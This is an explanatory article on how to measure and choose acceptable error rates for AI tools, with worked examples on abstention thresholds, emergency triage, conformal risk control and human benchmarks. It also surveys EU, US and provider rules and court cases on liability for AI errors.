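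Error reports are a poor way to measure how often failures happen. A hospital that receives 12 reports a month doesn't know how many errors went unnoticed, and the number of reports may rise simply because staff have found the reporting form. To estimate the error rate, the hospital needs to know how many outputs people used and roughly what share of errors they report. If the 12 reports come from 40,000 AI-written notes, and a recheck of a random sample suggests that staff report one error in 20, the actual number of errors is about 240, or 0.6% of notes.

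Public collections are even more selective. *RealHarm* (2025) reviewed publicly reported failures of AI applications from the deployer's point of view. It found that misinformation was the most common type of failure and that damage to reputation was the main harm to the organisations involved. But failures usually become public because they embarrass someone, so a public collection will include many embarrassing failures whatever the true mix of harms, and few cases like a missed blood test or an unfair rejection, which rarely make the news.

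*RealHarm* also tested whether current filters and moderation systems would have prevented the incidents, and found a significant gap in protection. Incident collections suit this kind of test because a safeguard that fails on a known incident has a definite weakness, even if the incident is rare. A deployer can run the same check on its own system before launch, using other deployers' past failures.

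## How is an acceptable error rate chosen?

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what the tool is used for. A rate of 1% is needlessly strict for a list of party ideas, but a tool that writes a million prescriptions a year would get 10,000 wrong at that rate. Chen and colleagues write that the medical journal JAMA sets a 1% threshold for decision-support software, but the reference they cite is a review of research on ChatGPT from a different journal, so there is no good reason to treat 1% as an official standard.

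A better starting point is how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### When to answer and when to abstain

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the average value of answering is

p − (1 − p)L

If an answer has probability p of being right, and it takes L right answers to make up for one wrong answer, then using the answer has a positive expected value when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This value is the decision threshold.

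| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Most benchmarks use the first row, which is why guessing always raises the expected score on them. Kalai and colleagues point out that the right penalty depends on the question. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of a lift.

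If a system's confidence is accurate, a 90% threshold will produce an error rate below 10%, because the system will also answer questions on which it has a 99% chance of being right.

Abstaining can also do harm. If it loses A points, the threshold falls to (L − A)/(1 + L). With L = 9 and A = 4, the system should answer when it has a better than 50% chance of being right, instead of the 90% required when A is zero. A is close to zero for a doctor who can soon ask a specialist, but it could be large for someone alone at night with chest pain.

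The rule also assumes that someone knows p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, notes that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model's estimate of its chance of success is accurate.

### Telling a model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested whether models adjust when the question includes the scoring rule, which they call an "open rubric". They reused the four models and the SimpleQA questions from their test of the consistency check. They added a sentence to each question stating how much credit abstaining would earn, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. With one exception, the models abstained more often each time the penalty rose.

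These are the average scores per question with a penalty of 1, where always abstaining would score zero:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The models still answered too often when the penalty was high. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, although it was instructed to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right.

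Instructions can also make a cautious model guess far more often. GPT-5-mini normally declined 63.2% of the questions, but only 1.5% when instructed that only correct answers would count. Its share of correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its share of wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. That is almost ten more wrong answers for each additional correct one, so the model's usual caution is worthwhile unless the harm from a wrong answer is at most about a tenth of the benefit from a correct one.

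Other researchers have found much weaker responses to stated penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried penalties from 0.1 to 100, and the models kept answering almost everything. The researchers then overrode the models' choices by applying the threshold to the confidence the models stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models listed, but every score stayed below zero. The models' stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reported 89% confidence on average, with a calibration error of about 50 percentage points.

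A model can also abstain more for reasons unrelated to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. When the prompt set a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A deployer who saw only the jump to 91% might conclude that the model was responding to the penalty. To find out, the deployer has to change only the penalty in the prompt and see whether the answers change.

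Developers can build the penalty into training instead. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), models penalized for wrong answers during training learned to abstain, and different penalties produced different levels of caution. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model meant to handle every penalty. This approach suits a tool with one narrow use better than a general chatbot, whose users may ask about party ideas and drug doses in the same conversation.

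### Missed emergencies and needless visits

A triage tool can make two kinds of error, and both have a cost. Let p be the chance that a patient has an emergency, C_FN the cost of missing one (a false negative), and C_FP the cost of a needless hospital visit (a false positive). Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and sending them to hospital has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. The tool should therefore refer the patient when

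p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold for sending a patient in is a 1 in 11 chance of an emergency, or about 9%. If 11 patients each have that chance, sending them all causes ten needless visits on average, and sending none misses one emergency on average. These outcomes are equally bad, so at that threshold neither choice is better.

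By the same rule, the tool should say "stay at home" only when the chance that there is no emergency is above 10 in 11, because that answer carries a penalty of 10 if it is wrong. This policy is expected to cause many needless visits, and a hospital that counts each one as a malfunction will be tempted to raise the level of risk at which the tool recommends a visit.

### Unstated priorities in emergency triage

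In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health failed to send about half of the emergency cases to hospital. It may not have detected the danger, in which case more medical knowledge would help. Or it may have detected the danger but required too much certainty before referring anyone, a problem that a lower threshold would reduce.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They gave the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning, for 18 configurations in all. In one conversation, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In another, they asked for a yes-or-no decision without saying how bad each kind of error would be. In further conversations, they specified this, from a missed emergency being 100 times as bad as a needless visit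 to the reverse.

Comparing a model's probabilities with its decisions shows how much relative weight it appears to give each kind of error. For example, if it refers patients whenever its estimated chance of an emergency is above 20%, the implied weight on a missed emergency is four times that on an unnecessary referral (80 to 20).

All 18 configurations were good at ranking patients by risk. On the main set of cases, they gave a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency at least 95% of the time. They did so 86% to 94% of the time on a larger set, which added textbook cases and counted borderline patients as emergencies. The larger set is the better guide because the emergencies in the main set covered only two conditions.

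By default, all the models leaned towards safety, but some did so much more strongly than others, and the strength of the leaning changed with the reasoning level. With high reasoning and no stated priority, the newer models that Yamin and colleagues compared with ChatGPT Health caught 94% to 100% of emergencies in the main set, with false alarms for 12% to 28% of other patients. ChatGPT Health had caught 48%, with a false alarm rate of about 10%. A hospital that switches models, or turns down the reasoning to save money, may therefore change its triage policy without anyone deciding to.

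Stating the priority usually helped. GPT-5-mini reportedly powered ChatGPT Health at the time of the original test. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in needless referrals. How closely models followed the stated ratio depended on the model:

| Configuration | Response to the stated cost ratio |
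|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at any reasoning level | Followed it closely |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but less than asked |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, without reasoning | Hardly moved |

Giving the models the threshold itself, such as 9%, worked about as well as giving them the ratio. These results are much better than those of Wang and colleagues or Moon. One likely reason is that the triage models only had to make a decision, while the models in the other tests also had to produce an answer. Moon cites earlier work in which models made better choices when researchers asked for the decision separately. Several of the triage models are also newer and much larger than Moon's.

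Most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so a predicted risk of 9% might not be a real risk of 9%. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of an emergency, but only 9% of them turn out to have one. A hospital that considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as a false alarm should then set the cutoff at 30%. It can find this cutoff without knowing why the model overestimates, by having doctors review a sample of local cases, testing different cutoffs on them, and choosing the one that leads to the least total harm. This works as long as the model ranks patients well and the relationship between its scores and real emergencies doesn't change.

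A badly placed threshold does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's failure. At the same 10% false alarm rate, a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did. Weighing missed emergencies differently against false alarms could not close that gap, though it was much smaller on the larger set of cases. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product's decisions may not have followed a single consistent set of priorities.

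The underlying models erred on the side of safety by default, so ChatGPT Health's tendency not to refer patients may have come from its instructions or from the format of the test. The researchers could not test this, because the January version of ChatGPT Health is no longer available and OpenAI has not published its instructions. The comparison is also uneven, because the models answered yes or no while ChatGPT Health chose between four levels of urgency, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the answer format alone can change the result.

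### One model at two helplines

The best setting depends on how many callers have an emergency, as well as on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless visit. Suppose a helpline can run a model at either of two settings. Setting A, like ChatGPT Health in the test, catches 48% of emergencies and gives false alarms to 10% of other callers. Setting B catches 97% of emergencies but gives false alarms to 20% of other callers. The table shows the results for 1,000 callers at a helpline where 10% have an emergency and at another where 1% do. Total harm counts a needless visit as 1 and a missed emergency as 10.

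| Callers with an emergency | Setting | Missed emergencies | Needless visits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 52 | 90 | 610 |
| 10% | B | 3 | 180 | 210 |
| 10% | Refer nobody | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1% | A | 5.2 | 99 | 151 |
| 1% | B | 0.3 | 198 | 201 |
| 1% | Refer nobody | 10 | 0 | 100 |

At the first helpline, switching from setting A to B prevents 49 missed emergencies and causes 90 more needless visits. B is therefore better if a missed emergency is worse than 90/49, or about 1.8, needless visits. At the second helpline, the switch prevents only 4.9 missed emergencies and causes 99 more needless visits, so B is better only if a missed emergency is worse than about 20 needless visits. If a missed emergency is as bad as 10 needless visits, the better setting for the same model is B at the first helpline and A at the second.

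The rows for referring nobody help to check whether the cost ratio is reasonable. With a ratio of 10, the second helpline would have the lowest total cost if it never sent anyone to hospital. Few people would accept that, which suggests they think a missed emergency is much worse than ten needless visits. With a ratio of 100, referring nobody has the highest total cost at that helpline, at 1,000, compared with 619 for A and 228 for B.

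If the model's probabilities were accurate for each helpline's callers, the same threshold of 1 in 11 would work at both, because the same symptoms would get a lower probability at the second. But a model that doesn't account for how rare emergencies are at a helpline will refer too many callers. A deployer should therefore retest a setting from an emergency department before using it at a general helpline.

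### Matching human performance

Many people would skip the cost ratios and ask only whether the AI is as good as the person who does the job now. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, sent a questionnaire to random samples of 500 doctors and 500 members of the public in Sweden. In one example, they described how well a nurse decides which patients with chest pain to refer, and asked how many errors an AI could make:

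| | Nurse | AI, according to doctors | AI, according to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred, out of 100 | 84 | At least 95 | 100 |
| Other patients referred needlessly, out of 100 | 66 | At most 50 | At most 50 |

Both the doctors and the public wanted the AI to make fewer errors of both kinds. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the tool has to be better than the nurse at telling seriously ill patients from the others. In University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson notes that it is easy to build an AI that never misses a serious disease by making it say that everyone is sick. No test could verify that an AI meets the public's demand for 100 out of 100. Only 45% of the doctors and 31% of the public replied, so the exact figures are uncertain.

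Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, found a similar gap in a Copenhagen radiology department, where staff had been surprised when a new AI tool for knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient. In a quick poll at a morning meeting, 44 staff accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from people but only 6.8% from AI. In an earlier study, people had made errors in 10% to 14% of such cases compared with experts, and the AI tool had an error rate of 13%. The tool was about as accurate as people, but its error rate was almost twice what the staff would accept from AI.

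Clinicians in other surveys have also set high standards. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64% wanted AI to be better than the average specialist when it screens for disease, and 80% wanted this when it supports a specialist's diagnosis. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30% of Australian dermatologists said AI's error rate should match that of the best-performing dermatologist.

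A strict standard can do harm if it keeps a worse option in place. Suppose an AI catches 90 of every 100 chest pain emergencies and needlessly refers 55 of every 100 patients without an emergency. It would fail the standard of both Swedish groups, even though it does better than the nurse on both measures. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an emergency, keeping the nurse instead of using the AI would mean six more missed emergencies and 99 more needless referrals.

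There is still a good reason to require a lower error rate from software than from a person. The women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more forgiving of radiologists' mistakes than of an AI's, mostly because they felt that it is human to err, but two of them pointed out that an AI's errors are systematic. A radiologist who misses a few cancers on a bad day harms a few patients, while a flaw in a widely used program can repeat the same miss in every clinic that uses it. This risk is also a reason to introduce the tool gradually and monitor it closely.

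In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people with this eye disease ranked different ways of making treatment decisions. They cared far more about the error rate and having a second check than about whether a human or an AI made the decision, and it hardly mattered to them whether a human did the check.

Matching the human error rate is not enough if the AI's errors are more serious. A nurse who misses 16 borderline cases does less damage than a program that misses 16 obvious heart attacks.

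### Matching the realistic alternative

The best person for the job is often unavailable. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026) argues in its introduction that even a modestly accurate AI can be valuable if it saves resources or gives more people access to care. Lenskjold and colleagues similarly ask whether a slightly less accurate AI might be worth using if it frees radiologists for more difficult scans.

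Suppose 100 people in a region have an emergency at night. Half of them call a nurse, who sends 84% of them to hospital. The other half decide for themselves, and 40% of them go. In total, 62 people go to hospital. A chatbot that refers 75% of emergencies to hospital misses more than the nurse does. But if only the people who wouldn't have called the nurse use it, and they follow its advice, the total rises to about 80.

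The comparison can change once the tool exists. If the people who used to call the nurse switch to the chatbot, the total falls to 75. That is still better than before the chatbot, but the region would do better to keep the nurse's line open and publicize it. A deployer therefore needs to know what its users would otherwise have done, and to check again after launch.

This standard isn't always lenient. The chatbots in the trial by Bean and colleagues failed it because their users did no better than people who mostly used web search.

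### Reducing risk as far as practicable

A deployer whose tool only has to match a nurse or a search engine can stop improving it at that point. British health and safety law goes further and requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal interpreted "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

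Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot already makes fewer errors than its staff, and a second check would cost £15,000 a year and prevent an average of £10,000 of harm a year. The pharmacy would not add the check under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. It would probably have to add it under the stricter test, because a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

A standard that requires every practicable precaution becomes stricter as safeguards get easier to add. After Rao and colleagues showed that a simple link checker could remove most of the dead links from a model's answers, it became hard to justify a research product without one. But meeting this standard doesn't make the remaining risk acceptable. A hospital should not use a dosing tool that kills one patient in a thousand, even with every practicable precaution in place, so it also needs an upper limit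 on the harm it will accept.

### Keeping to a limit with conformal risk control

Once a deployer has chosen a limit, such as missing at most 5% of emergencies, it has to find a setting that meets that limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced a method of the same name that does this using cases for which the right answer is known.

For the triage tool, doctors first collect n cases that were real emergencies. The deployer runs the tool on them at different thresholds, and counts how many it misses at each one. It then picks the highest threshold, and so the fewest needless referrals, for which

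(missed cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 5%

The extra 1 counts the next patient as a miss, because nobody knows yet what the tool will do with that patient. With 199 cases, the tool can miss up to nine, since (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is 5%. With 19 cases, it cannot miss any. With fewer than 19, even zero misses would exceed the limit, so the only setting that meets it is to refer everyone.

If the method's assumptions hold, the chance of missing the next emergency is at most 5%, however bad the model is. But a bad model will need a very low threshold, which causes many needless visits. The deployer still has to choose the limit and decide whether it justifies those visits.

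The main assumption is that the data are "exchangeable", meaning the order of the cases carries no information, so the next patient could just as well have been one of those the doctors reviewed. This fails if the hospital reviews its cases in summer and uses the tool in flu season, or if the provider updates the model. In Moon's experiments, when the required certainty was 75%, a threshold set on questions from one trivia collection did worse on another collection than the simple line offering "I abstain". *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to cases that aren't exchangeable by giving more weight to the reviewed cases most relevant to the new one.

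The guarantee also assumes that the error being limited never increases as the tool becomes more cautious. This holds for missed emergencies, because lowering the threshold can't cause new misses. It doesn't hold for the total harm from both kinds of error, because a more cautious tool causes more needless visits. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this assumption the guarantee can fail by an arbitrarily large amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if the chosen setting is stable, meaning roughly that adding one case to the data hardly changes the result.

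Even when the assumptions hold, the 5% is an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average is taken over the random choice of reviewed cases as well as the next patient, so a hospital that happened to review unusually easy cases could end up with a tool that misses more than 5% of emergencies. The 5% is also an average across patients, so a tool that misses 20% of emergencies in children and 3.3% in adults meets the limit if one emergency in ten is a child's. To protect children, the hospital would have to apply the method to them separately, which requires reviewing at least 19 children's emergencies.

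### Costs that are hard to compare or fall on different people

Any triage policy compares the harm of a missed heart attack with that of a wasted evening, even if the comparison seems wrong and nobody writes it down. If 10% of a helpline's callers have an emergency, preferring setting A to setting B means treating a missed emergency as less than 1.8 times as bad as a needless visit. The helpline's managers might be horrified by this ratio, and stating it gives them a chance to reject it.

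They also don't need to agree on an exact number. At that helpline, someone who thinks a missed emergency is five times as bad as a needless visit and someone who thinks it is 500 times as bad should both choose B over A. Their disagreement matters only if the break-even ratio lies between their two numbers. If it does, they know they disagree about how much worse a missed emergency is, and more testing of the model won't settle that.

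The objection is stronger when the errors harm different people, because a cost ratio can describe the conflict between them but can't resolve it. Yamin and colleagues write that a crowded emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different trade-offs. The parent might choose a ratio of 1,000, but the other patients in the waiting room would bear some of the harm.

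Setting a separate error limit for each group offers some protection. A hospital could require that the tool miss no more than 5% of emergencies among women and no more than 5% among men, then choose the setting within those limits whose errors do the least total harm. Some harms should not be weighed against benefits at all. For example, an employer should not be able to justify racial discrimination by showing that the tool saves recruiters enough time.

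Using the same threshold for everyone does not guarantee equal treatment. Suppose a model's probabilities are accurate for men but only half as high as they should be for women. With a threshold of 1 in 11, the tool will send a man to hospital when his real chance of an emergency is at least 1 in 11, but a woman only when hers is at least 2 in 11. The hospital would then be treating a missed emergency as 10 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit for men, but only 4.5 times as bad for women.

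## Who sets the limits, and who is liable when an error does harm?

Responsibility is hard to assign because the deployer doesn't control the model and the provider doesn't know every use of it. A hospital that sets the threshold for its triage tool, for example, often rents the underlying model from a provider that can change it. If an update makes the model's risk estimates slightly lower, the tool will start sending home some patients it would previously have referred, even though the hospital hasn't changed the threshold. The provider may sell the same model to airlines, schools and law firms without knowing that anyone uses it to sort patients.

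The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Many of these devices will run on another company's model, which may influence the device's refusals, content rules and version control, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The manufacturer must still evaluate the finished device, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The FDA asked how manufacturers could detect changes to a model they don't own, for example through contracts that require the developer to announce them.

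The FDA also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, which device manufacturers could then cite in their own applications. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to the maker of a drug's gel capsule, who might show the recipe to the regulator but not to the drug company. This information would help the FDA assess a new device, but hospitals wouldn't learn from it if the model suddenly changed.

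*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is convincing for a flaw in the model or the device, but less so for a local problem, since a developer can't easily know that doctors at one clinic have stopped reading the notes they sign.

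### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mostly regulates AI systems by their use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. Or its intended purpose can be on a list in Annex III of the Act. The list names particular tasks, so two uses in the same field can fall on different sides of the line:

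| Field | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Grading exams or deciding admissions | Explaining a maths rule |
| Law | Helping a judge research the law | Helping a private lawyer research the law |
| Employment | Ranking job applicants | Summarising a staff meeting |
| Public services | Deciding who is eligible for a benefit | Giving an office's opening hours |
| Health | Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Reminding patients of appointments |

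The row on law reflects that an error in a judge's order is harder to undo than one in a lawyer's filing, even though filings have produced far more documented AI errors.

A system with a listed purpose can still avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people can't use this exception. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* says that adding a human reviewer doesn't change the category, because it doesn't change what the system is for. This is sensible, since reviewers often accept faulty advice.

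Classification is harder for a general-purpose chatbot because it has no single purpose. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by giving a system a new purpose, for example by setting up an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

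None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published a law postponing them (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until then, if an AI tool wrongly rejects someone for a job in the EU, that person has to rely on older laws, such as discrimination and data protection law.

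### Requirements without a numerical limit

Even when these requirements apply, they don't set a maximum error rate. Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, including by staying aware of automation bias and by overriding an output or stopping the system. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

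There are good reasons not to set one limit for every high-risk use, but the Act leaves the first judgment of what limit is acceptable to the provider, which profits from selling the system. Regulators can challenge that judgment, but they will have no fixed number to compare it with.

A declared accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 job applicants are qualified, and a tool rejects all 900 unqualified applicants and 50 of the qualified ones. The tool has made 50 mistakes, so it is 95% accurate, but it has rejected half of the qualified applicants. The declaration is useful only if it gives separate rates for wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances.

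### When medical software counts as a device in the United States

US law excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the FDA reissued in January, explains the conditions. The software must work from medical information such as records and guidelines, not from scans or raw signals. It must give recommendations to a health professional without replacing their judgment. It must let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

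The FDA considers this review unlikely when a decision is urgent. Software can therefore become a regulated device because its user has less time, even if it otherwise does the same thing:

| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA oversees it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for back pain after an injury |
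| Proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |

The first two rows deal with u, the term in the expected harm formula for the chance that someone acts on an error. But the rule depends on whether a doctor *could* review the advice, and the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that having time for a review doesn't mean it will work.

Software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device under the same guidance. A chatbot that tells someone with asthma to wait two days seems to qualify. But MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots did not fall under the FDA's purview. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

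One explanation is that the definition depends on how the maker intends the product to be used, and companies present general chatbots as tools for many tasks, not for diagnosis. A company can keep its product unregulated by choosing its words and features carefully. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises makers of wellness products to keep their marketing consistent with wellness use and to avoid features that imply diagnosis or medical management.

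As a result, doctors may get a tested product while patients at home use an untested one, although patients are worse at recognising a medical error. The discussion paper suggests that patient-facing functions may need stricter controls because of this difference in expertise, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Those controls would only help people whose chatbot counts as a medical device.

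The FDA paper proposes rating each software function on two scales: how far it directs or carries out an action, and how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output. These correspond roughly to u and severity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the approach in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to apply it only to software that meets the legal definition of a device. Covington points out that the FDA paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions meet that definition. The paper is for discussion only and isn't draft guidance, so binding rules may be years away.

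### State laws on professional advice

Some American states have passed laws on chatbots that act like professionals. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bans AI products from using titles or wording that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists can still use it for administrative work. A 2025 Nevada law prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care.

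These laws deal with different harms. California's law prevents misplaced trust but doesn't require the advice to be safe, so a chatbot can recommend a dangerous dose and still comply if it doesn't pretend to be a doctor. The Illinois law prevents bad AI therapy by banning all AI therapy, which also removes any benefit for people who can't find or afford a therapist.

### Providers' usage policies

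Providers also limit the use of their models by contract. They revise these policies often, so the table gives the date of each version:

| Policy | Uses | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice | A licensed professional must be appropriately involved |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, education, credit and medicine | A human must review them |
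| Anthropic, September 2025 | Advice or decisions that directly affect consumers in areas such as law, healthcare, finance, employment and housing | A qualified professional must review them first, and the deployer must disclose the use of AI |
| Google, December 2024 | Automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment, healthcare, law and housing | A human must supervise them |

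Anthropic's condition was the most specific because it specified who had to review the output and when. Google's required only supervision, which might mean looking at a sample of decisions. None of the policies defined how careful a review had to be. A company could therefore call it human review when a recruiter approves 400 rejections in an hour, spending about nine seconds on each.

The categories also have gaps. Anthropic's healthcare category left out wellness advice, including on nutrition, so the requirement for a professional might not have applied to a question like the one in the bromism case.

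A usage policy is mainly an agreement between the provider and its customer. If the provider learns that an employer is ignoring the policy, it can close the employer's account. A rejected job applicant isn't a party to the agreement and usually can't enforce it.

### Air Canada's answer about funeral fares

The best-known ruling against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a British Columbia tribunal in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow refunds for travel that had already taken place.

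Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", according to Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability*. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was less reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

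The ruling concerned a small sum and does not bind other courts. But its reasoning fits many customer service cases, because the company chose the tool, had the correct information, and could have tested the chatbot's answers against its own policy, while the customer could rely only on what the company said.

### A false accusation that nobody believed

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Riehl had already seen warnings that the system could make mistakes, and a message that it couldn't open the link he gave it. He soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

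Walters sued for defamation, which requires a false statement that a reader could reasonably take as fact. The court found that a reader in Riehl's position could not have done so. It also rejected the claim for other reasons, including that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault and had conceded that he suffered no actual damages. The case is therefore weak evidence that a warning alone protects a provider. A court might have decided differently if Riehl had believed the summary and printed it.

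Besides the warnings, the two cases differ in how each person used the output. Moffatt asked a company about its own rules and spent money because of the answer. Riehl was checking a story and had other documents to compare with the summary. Both outputs were wrong, but only Moffatt suffered a loss.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled on false statements in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Two related publishing companies had sued Google. According to the judgment (LG München I, 2026), Google suggested adding the German word for "scam" when someone typed one company's name into the search box. The overview then linked the publishers to subscription traps and other dishonest practices. The companies said it had confused them with unrelated businesses.

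The companies first found the text on 20 January. Their lawyers complained on 2 February, and Google replied that it couldn't process a complaint sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. The companies say a similar text still appeared on 10 February. Google asked them for more information on 24 February and later replaced the text with one that distinguished the publishers from the other businesses.

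Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. German law usually makes search engines liable for such material only after they learn of an obvious violation. The court decided that the AI overview was Google's own statement, so Google was liable without a prior warning. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court reached this decision because the text was a self-contained account in new words, it contained claims found in none of the sources, and an average user would read it as Google's answer. The judges were also concerned that people harmed by invented claims would otherwise have no legal remedy, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

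Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court rejected this argument (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Evidence on how people use AI supports the court, since many don't check answers even when checking is easy. Removing the faulty text didn't resolve the case either, because the system could generate something similar again.

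The ruling is an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and it doesn't award damages. Google said it would appeal. Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about overviews that recommended cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz thinks the decisions are compatible, because the Berlin overview stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them. If other courts follow this distinction, a provider will run a greater legal risk when its system goes beyond its sources.

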